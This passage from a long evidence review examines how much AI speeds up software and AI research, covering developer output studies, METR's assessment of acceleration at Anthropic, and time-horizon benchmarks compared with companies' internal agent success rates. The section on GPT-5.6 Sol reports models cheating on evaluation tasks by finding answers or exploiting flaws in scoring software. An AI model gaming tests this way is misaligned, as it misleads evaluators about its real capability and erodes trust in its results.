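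Selection is a problem here too, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The 1.4 to 2 range is fairly close to what He and colleagues found in company records. That makes it more believable as a rough figure, but pull requests don't measure value either. Companies that want better estimates could check claims against timed tasks and finished work, and METR suggests asking managers as well as the people using the tools.

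### Finished products

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the largest study of the later stages of software work, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have used AI without leaving a trace. They measured output at six stages, ending with releases, the numbered versions of a program that people can install.

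| Weekly output | Level with AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These totals add up separate estimates for different groups, from users of autocomplete in 2022 to users of agents in 2025, so no single group of developers improved by exactly these amounts. AI also tends to write longer code, which exaggerates the first row. Developers may adopt new tools just before busy periods, so Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by about 23% after developers adopted a popular packaging tool. Busy periods could explain some of the increase with AI, but probably not most of it.

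The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the work behind a release is coding. If commits are a fair measure of coding speed, and releases rise to 1.3 times their earlier level when coding becomes 2.8 times as fast, then coding is only about 36% of the work. At that share, even instant coding would raise releases by no more than about 56%.

Demirer and colleagues' own model can give a lower limit on output than the simple formula does. The limit depends on how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage, such as review. They estimate this "elasticity of substitution" at 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code can't make up for the shortage at all. Suppose a 1% increase in code would at first raise the next stage's output by 0.6%. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited code could raise that output to 2.5 times its original level, which matches the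 simple formula. With an elasticity of 0.25, the limit is only about 1.4 times. This figure is so low partly because the model keeps human effort at the next stage fixed, while in reality programmers can use some of the time they save to review code.

Even released software may not reach many users. In four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, developers published more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of them. Demirer and colleagues can't tell from their data whether the extra apps are poor or people need more time to find them. Demirer told MIT Sloan he was hearing that developers could do in minutes what used to take a whole day. That can be true of many tasks even if releases rise by less than a third.

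Public GitHub projects and app stores leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves, so the economy could be gaining more than these figures suggest. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, a running review of the evidence, Imas first concluded that the gains in individual studies weren't yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to those statistics, he saw the first signs of the gains in them.

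### When the accelerated share grows

A limit of 2.5 holds only while *f* stays at 60%, and *f* grows when AI takes over work from people. Autocomplete only suggests lines of code. Agents that work alongside a developer can edit whole files and run tests, and agents that work unattended can submit complete pull requests. People still decide what to release and usually review the code first. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect AI to ease these bottlenecks as it improves.

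*AI 2027* assumes this happens very fast. In the formula, its March 2027 figures (30 times for thinking, 4 times for algorithmic progress) give an *f* of about 78%. By September both figures are about 50, which requires *f* to be 100%, so that no work waits for people or experiments. The forecasters could reply that thousands of copies working in parallel make the effective speed much higher than 50. But even with unlimited speed, *f* would have to rise from 75% to 98% in six months, unless better ideas greatly reduced the amount of work needed.

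People can also raise *f* by doing less. If review takes 20% of the time and a team stops reviewing, it works 1.25 times as fast without any help from AI. At the company that He and colleagues studied, human reviews declined, although automated reviews rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would miss defects that take months to appear.

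*On Autopilot* (2026) reports that people in open-source projects closed most pull requests written jointly by humans and AI without any explicit review. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026) found that developers in such projects rewrite or delete agents' code more often than human-written code. A fair measure of speed should include the time developers spend on these changes.

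Forecasters can fairly reply that the trials in all of these studies lag behind the newest models. None of the data on developers' output is from after April 2026, and METR's second trial used tools from late 2025. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later. Some of the gap between what people report and what trials find may therefore come from better models rather than exaggeration.

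Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. The tool's effect on their commits fell and then leveled off under two versions of Anthropic's Opus model, then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience at their company. When they tested a made-up release date as a check, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. If better models were responsible, trials from 2025 understate how much AI speeds up coding today, possibly by a lot.

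Faster coding alone would not raise the limit, though. With autocomplete, commits rose by 36% and releases by 10%. With agents working alongside developers, commits rose by 109% but releases by only 20%, so the gap between code and finished software had widened by the end of 2025. If newer models are taking over the rest of the work, releases should start to catch up with commits without a rise in defects or later repairs.

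## Testing whether AI is speeding up AI research

Forecasts of very fast progress mostly depend on AI helping companies build better AI, which then helps them even more. Faster coding is weak evidence that this has started, because coding is only part of research. A more direct test is to measure whether AI systems are improving faster than they used to, then estimate how much of the increase AI caused. Testers need both steps because progress could speed up for some other reason, such as a surge in spending. AI could also be helping a great deal while progress continues at its old pace, if discoveries are getting harder to make.

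The most thorough attempt so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on computing power, hiring, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

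### Measuring the acceleration

The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty of one method. With other choices of data and analysis, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's overall estimate is about 2, with a range from 1.3 to 3. It compares the present pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025 and draws partly on evidence that METR could not publish. Most of the project's staff share this judgement, but METR says the team still disagrees about how to read the evidence.

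The result depends heavily on models that the public has never used. The Indian Express reports that METR's data included three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. In the system card for Haiku 5.5 (the technical and safety document that comes with the model), Anthropic had earlier estimated an acceleration of 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

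Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic built Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. A single jump and a lasting increase in speed look much the same for the first few months. Anyone who repeats the calculation should also date every model by the same event, because using release dates for old models and the end of training for new ones would make recent progress look faster than it was.

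METR's conclusion applies only to "well-specified tasks", which software or a language model can grade. Companies can train models directly on these tasks because automatic grading gives immediate feedback, so models may be improving much faster at them than at messier work, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year of effort. Anthropic's models also score near the maximum on a growing number of the company's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

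METR also lists reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. That share applies only to the increase over the old pace. At 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9, and AI's share would be 80% of that, or 0.72. AI alone would therefore have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Using METR's rounder figure of 2 instead of 1.9 gives 1.8.

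| Total acceleration | If AI caused half of it | If AI caused 80% | If AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3 |

The 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card is an earlier estimate of the total acceleration. It matches AI's share of METR's later estimate only by coincidence.

The calculation also mixes two periods, because the 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025 and the 80% is for October 2026. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, so AI's average contribution over the year was probably below 1.7. Its contribution today could be higher if progress has continued to speed up.

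Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold depends partly on which of these numbers counts. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold as having two parts. Overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. On this reading, the total of 1.9 or 2 counts, and Anthropic is at or very near the threshold. If AI's contribution alone had to reach 2, the total would have to reach 2.25, using METR's figure of 80%.

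Comparing the 1.7 with the multiplier in *AI 2027* also requires a conversion, because that multiplier covers only algorithms. If computing power accounts for half of normal progress, AI has to make algorithms advance 2.4 times as fast to raise the overall rate to 1.7. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so 2.4 in October is about on schedule. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. That is roughly right if overall progress has doubled and AI caused all of the increase, since algorithms would then be advancing three times as fast.

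### Other explanations

Anthropic may have been catching up with its competitors by adopting methods that already worked elsewhere, which would let it improve faster than the field for a while. The drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers fits this explanation. METR suggests two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its figures show, which would make 1.9 too high. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison misleading and 1.4 possibly too low.

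Anthropic's future progress should help distinguish between these explanations. If Anthropic was mostly catching up, its progress should slow once it has nobody left to copy. If AI is the main cause, progress should stay fast or speed up further as the models improve.

The acceleration could also come from a slow starting point. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If the company's normal pace was 25% higher than METR's baseline, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.5. A slow baseline matters even more for Anthropic's threshold, which is based on the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, because an average over a slow period would be too easy to double.

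The most obvious rival explanation is greater spending, since companies have mostly improved their models by training them with more computing power. METR says it is confident that this did not cause the acceleration. Growing computing power still contributed to progress, but it could explain a faster pace only if it had grown faster than before, and METR found that the growth in computing power used for training had not sped up. This finding doesn't rule out other spending, and Anthropic may also have put more money into data, experiments or staff. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* names hiring as a possible contributor.

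Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and has not seen the unredacted version, doubts that any amount of hiring could have sped up research this much. A team of ten doesn't do ten times as much useful work per hour as one person. She also argues that a faster pace is hard to sustain, because researchers find the easy improvements first and so reach the difficult ones sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to keep up the old pace. If neither is growing faster now, keeping up the new pace requires more and more research labour from another source, and AI is the obvious candidate.

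This argument is stronger for October 2026 than for late 2025. A good new training method could have started the acceleration without any help from AI, and METR's view that other causes mattered early on allows for this. But a single method would have to keep producing gains for a year to explain the whole increase. Two or three such methods in a row might also explain it, and an outsider would have trouble distinguishing this from AI-driven progress.

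### What outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to Xataka, this included estimates of how much training had sped up, forecasts for future models, and the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms. A sceptic would most want to see that breakdown, because it would help show whether the 80% is reasonable. The redactions also cover much of the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge METR's tentative view that nothing will obviously stop progress from speeding up further in the next 12 months.

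Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where it stands against its threshold.

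Anthropic's earlier public statements are a reason to want the details. In August, its public report said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says a private version of the report was less definite. The private version's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2 times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in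 either number, yet readers of the public version learned only that the figure was below 2.

METR is a more credible source than Anthropic. It took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down a job offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. The result also went against METR's expectations, which makes wishful thinking a less likely explanation. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power. But METR depends on companies for access, which it admits it could lose in future by criticising redactions.

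### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Anthropic employees reported a twelvefold productivity gain with the company's best internal model, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because employees gave them with little effort in Slack polls. Even an accurate answer would describe one person's work, not the company's progress. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, wording and coarse questions.

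Cotra thinks the figure may still be about right, because she reaches a similar one from the other direction. She treats a model's capability as the product of two things: the computing power used in training and the "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Her calculation goes as follows:

1. If overall progress doubles while computing power grows at its usual rate, algorithms have to advance by more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. Those figures are correct if algorithms normally account for between two thirds and half of progress. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because the total acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
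2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To go two to three times as fast, a company needs four to nine times as much research labour.
3. After months of faster progress, the remaining improvements are harder to find, so the necessary uplift rises to perhaps 10 times.

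She means that AI would have to help as much as giving every researcher ten days of work time per calendar day. She calls the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on AI's share. If AI raised overall progress to only 1.7 times its old rate, the first two steps would give about four to six times as much labour. The agreement between her 10 and the employees' 12 is therefore only weak evidence for either number.

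Large gains for engineers can have little effect on overall progress because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are one source of progress. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering at the leading companies 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. METR's study led several forecasters to bring their dates forward.

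### Working from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, estimated the uplift to Anthropic's researchers from a figure that is much easier to count. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, so Kwa used a standard economic formula for output that needs two inputs:

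*U* = *M*^*β*

Here *U* is the researcher's uplift, *M* is the increase in code, and *β* is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If they spent half their time coding, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

The formula assumes a particular relationship between code and the rest of the work, but the answer changes little under others. Suppose extra code is of little use without more thinking and experiments. Researchers would then spend less of their time coding, only 17% in one of Kwa's cases, so AI must have made coding 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. The time saved still multiplies their output by 2.75. If code can easily replace other work, they would spend 95% of their time coding, and AI need only have made coding 4.2 times as fast. Their output is then multiplied by about 3.1.

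The usefulness of the new code matters much more than that relationship. AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most, and allowing for this lowers the range to 2.3 to 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase is 4.4 times and the uplift falls to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleagues, for example, have generated diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check.

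Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His result also conflicts with evidence from public software projects, where Demirer and colleagues found that extra code was a very poor substitute for human effort at later stages, with an elasticity of 0.25. Their measure concerns finished software, so it isn't quite the same as Kwa's. But in his model, an elasticity as low as 0.3 would mean AI had made coding more than 100 times as fast, which he finds implausible. Either research depends less on the work around the code than software products do, or much of Anthropic's extra code is worth little.

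Kwa estimates the pace of research using a rule of thumb from Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55 because computing power matters almost as much as labour. An uplift of 2.5 then makes research about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.7 probably doesn't confirm the similar figure from METR's study, because Kwa's data come from the spring and leave out any help with work other than coding. If his 1.7 describes only the search for better algorithms, Cotra's first step would reduce it to between 1.3 and 1.4 for AI progress as a whole. That would still be consistent with a larger effect by October, since the amount of code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026.

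### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. Anthropic said in September 2026 that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The increase is striking, but the index doesn't measure how much faster the research is going. If that 26% of the work used to take 26% of everyone's time and now takes none, the same people can get through their work about 1.35 times as fast. They would gain less if they had to spend time supervising Claude, and more if it also helped with the other 74%.

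Benjamin Todd, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's trend and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection is based on a few months of data, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. AI may also automate the hardest parts of the research last. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers had seen "signs of life". They told METR that AI was mostly speeding up research by assisting people.

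### Looking for the acceleration in public data

Outsiders can run the first step of the test on published scores. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and a curve that steadily steepens, and checked which best predicted results it had held back. Holding results back is sensible because a flexible curve can nearly always fit old data well by following its random ups and downs. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index built from mathematics tests.

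Epoch AI links this acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Companies introduced them in 2024, when AI was giving researchers far less help than it does now. A new kind of model can evidently speed up progress by itself, so acceleration in a public trend can pass the first step of the test while providing little evidence about the second.

Public and internal indexes may also disagree because they contain different tests. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and more tasks that models do on their own, while progress at the top of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. Todd would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding and working independently matter more for automating AI research. These are also the skills Anthropic has most reason to train,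 so its index could rise quickly even if its models were improving more slowly at everything else.

Once Anthropic releases its unreleased models, or successors at least as good, outsiders can do a fairly simple check by running the same public tests on them as on older models. If the scores of Anthropic's models on Epoch's index then rise about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, METR's main measurement will have held up on tests that Anthropic didn't choose. If the scores keep rising at the old rate, the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of task in Anthropic's own index.

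## Testing how long a task AI can finish alone

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do without help. In 2026 OpenAI and Google began publishing how often their agents finish tasks set by their own staff, so the time horizon can now be compared with real work. Benchmark estimates put the length of task that the best models finish 80% of the time at roughly six to nine hours, while the companies' records put it at 9 to 16 minutes.

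### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% success completes half of the tasks that take people four hours, though it might need only ten minutes for each. The calculation has four steps:

1. METR has people with relevant skills do the tasks, and times them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from 66 single steps of software work, which take 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.
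2. The model attempts the same tasks, and software scores each attempt.
3. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. METR reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has this formula:

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person takes, *h* is the 50% horizon (the value of *t* at which *P* is one half), and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h*/4^(1/*β*). Because of the logarithm, going from one hour to two is the same step as going from ten hours to twenty.

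The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a *β* of about 0.58. With that *β*, the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks, 43% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of tasks that take two working days, so it would still fail at many tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon and succeed at some much longer ones.

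The method is valuable because it puts very different models on one scale. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about 50 minutes. Horizons have also been growing faster. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

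### Errors in the human times

The results depend on how long each task takes people, and METR's figures for this are less exact than they look. METR averages the times of successful attempts at each task and treats that average as if it were certain. It leaves out people who gave up, and it estimates the time for tasks that nobody finished.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with these uncertainties included. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that several people gave up on is harder than the successful times suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

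The growth rate of the models' time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon without changing the growth rate. Only an error that varies with task length would change it. ErnestScribbler suggests one that he could not test, which is that METR may have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks. If so, METR's time estimates for those tasks are too low, and it is underestimating the newest models by more than the old ones.

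### When models reach the end of the test

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on its ability. METR had enlarged the task set in January, but its February 2026 progress report already described the new version as nearly saturated. METR later warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running tracker, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

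Such a value can mean very little. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and estimated a horizon of anywhere from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the work, for example by finding the answers or exploiting a flaw in the scoring software. Counting those attempts as failures gives the lowest horizon, counting them as successes gives the highest, and leaving them out gives one in between.

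The formula shows how one model's horizon can have a 25-fold range. Suppose *β* is 0.6, close to the value for Opus 4.5. A model that completes 44% of 16-hour tasks then has a horizon of 11 hours, and one that completes 84% has a horizon of about 270 hours. So if METR's decision about cheating roughly doubles the success rate on the longest tasks, it can multiply the horizon by 25. The 270-hour figure depends entirely on the curve keeping the same shape far beyond the longest task in that set.

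Counting cheating as failure makes the most sense when judging whether AI can replace a worker, because an employer doesn't get the work if the model cheats. But this can underestimate the model's ability, since a model that takes a shortcut might have completed the task honestly if the shortcut had not been available. Forecasters who use time horizons should therefore say in advance how they will treat cheating.

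### METR's November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update with a new set of tasks, which METR published on 20 November. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, though models did worse on tasks that require judgement.

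The reported doubling time is 3.6 months, which would multiply the horizon by about ten in a year. That is much faster than the historical rate in Greenblatt's figures, but it isn't clear evidence of a recent speed-up, because METR's January 2026 revision had already put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, just under three months. These estimates depend heavily on the tasks and on the first and last models included, so a difference of a few weeks means little.

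With the new tasks, METR can again find work that the best models fail at, but timing several people on a job that takes weeks is slow and expensive. The lengths of the longest tasks are estimates, and the errors in human times that ErnestScribbler found could be larger for those tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics, and such checks matter more as the horizons get longer. A horizon is much more believable if it falls within the range of task lengths METR tested. Success should also fall fairly steadily as tasks get longer. If a model completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 55% of 30-hour tasks, the curve is almost flat, and a few lucky attempts could move the 50% point by weeks. In that case, something other than length makes the tasks hard for the model, and testers should report the success rates without calculating a horizon from them.

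### How often agents finish the companies' own work

OpenAI's figures come from tasks that its researchers gave to coding agents in the course of their work. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

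OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the task lengths itself. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. If whoever scored the tasks missed some of those mistakes, the true success rates are lower.

The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the post, they succeeded at 72% of technical questions and 29% of attempts to build environments for training and testing models. The lowest rate in that report is 25%, for the code that runs finished models for users. Doubling a task's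 length lowers the success rate by 11 percentage points in the table's October figures, whereas changing the kind of task can lower it by more than 50.

Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam puts the 80% horizon in that chart at around nine minutes. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a growth rate.

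### Checking Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

Naam bases his case against the benchmark charts on the 80% horizon at each company. He divides the horizon that benchmarks would predict by the one he finds in the company's data. He gives the ratios and the real-work figures, and multiplying them shows which benchmark values he must have used:

| Company | 80% horizon on real work | Naam's ratio | Implied benchmark horizon |
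|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes, after adjustment | 33 | 8.8 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6.2 hours |

Both values in the last column are Naam's estimates, not METR measurements. He derived them from scores on Epoch's capability index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. The last METR measurement he cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. By his rule, a model with an 8.8-hour horizon would score nearly six points higher than that one, which is plausible for the best models of late 2026.

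The gap would remain large under other assumptions. If a doubling took seven points instead of five, the OpenAI ratio would fall from 33 to about 26. Even if benchmark horizons had not grown since Mythos Preview, the ratios would be 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. A 2.3-fold error, which ErnestScribbler considers, would reduce the OpenAI ratio from 33 to 14.

The two ratios are not quite comparable. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the agents' tools. He describes no such adjustment for Google, which may explain some of the difference between 33 and 41. The adjustment works against his argument because it makes OpenAI's agents look better, and he reports that this uncertainty does not much change any of his overall conclusions.

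### People who already know the code

METR's human times, like Greenblatt's, are for people new to the project. Naam reports that METR knew insiders would be faster and that estimates of the difference went as high as tenfold.

If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know its code well, then a task it counts as one hour might count as several hours in METR's set. At the full factor of ten, the 8.8 benchmark hours become 53 minutes of an insider's time and the 6.2 hours become 37 minutes. The gaps then shrink to about 3.3 times at OpenAI and 4.1 times at Google, or twice that at a factor of five. Familiarity with the code could therefore be the largest single cause of the gaps, but it can't fully explain them unless the factor is much greater than ten.

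A model with a six-hour horizon on METR's scale might save about 40 minutes for an employee who already knows the job.

### Ambiguous tasks and broken tools

An agent may fail because a researcher asked for something vague or impossible, or because a tool failed halfway through. A human expert might have failed too, or would at least have asked what the researcher meant. METR's tasks mostly avoid this problem because their instructions are meant to be unambiguous.

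Impossible tasks can greatly lower a measured 80% horizon. If nobody could finish 20% of the tasks at every length, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, so its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter at OpenAI. It fits METR's formula to each month's two success rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale). It then repeats the fit assuming that 10% or 20% of the tasks were hopeless in both months.

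| Hopeless tasks | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 1 hour | 3 hours | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 20% | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 19 minutes | 44 minutes |

Even if a fifth of the tasks were hopeless, the 80% horizon in October would be only 44 minutes, a twelfth of 8.8 hours. But also applying the tenfold allowance for people who know the code would reduce the 8.8 hours to 53 minutes, nearly closing the gap. Both assumptions are generous, so this result is closer to a limit than to a best guess.

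The first row's 16 minutes matches Naam's adjusted figure only by coincidence. His figure before the adjustment must be lower, which suggests that agents fail at more short tasks than a curve fitted to the longer ones would predict. Hopeless tasks and broken tools would cause this pattern, although some short tasks may just be hard for AI.

The 80% values in this table are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they lie far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks tested. If agents had completed 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the first row's 80% horizon would be 36 minutes, more than twice the value in the table. Worse results on long tasks make the curve steeper, and a steeper curve rises to 80% sooner as tasks get shorter. A reliable 80% horizon requires good data on tasks that take a few minutes.

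### Which tasks people give to AI

METR chooses its tasks, but OpenAI's researchers decide for themselves which tasks to give to agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI* reports the company's warning that staff may have chosen different tasks as the models improved. This could distort the trend in either direction.

Suppose agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of everything else. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate rises 16 points, from 36% to 52%, without any improvement in the model. For comparison, OpenAI reported a rise of 23 points for two-to-four-hour tasks. Researchers would cause this kind of shift if they learned what agents are good at and gave them more of those tasks.

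Researchers may also give agents more ambitious tasks. According to the same report, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. People who use agents that heavily probably give them many jobs they would once have done themselves, and have less time to write clear instructions for each. The success rate could then understate how much the agents have improved.

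OpenAI could settle much of this by running each new model on the same fixed sample of old tasks. It could also publish success rates for each combination of task length and type, so that others could compare models on the same mix of tasks.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

The last explanation is that real work is harder for AI than benchmark tasks of the same length. METR rated its original tasks for "messiness" on a scale of 0 to 16. The longer ones averaged 3.2, and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR found broadly similar trends for its tidier and messier tasks, but none were as messy as writing a good paper, so the result is little evidence of how AI would do on a research project.

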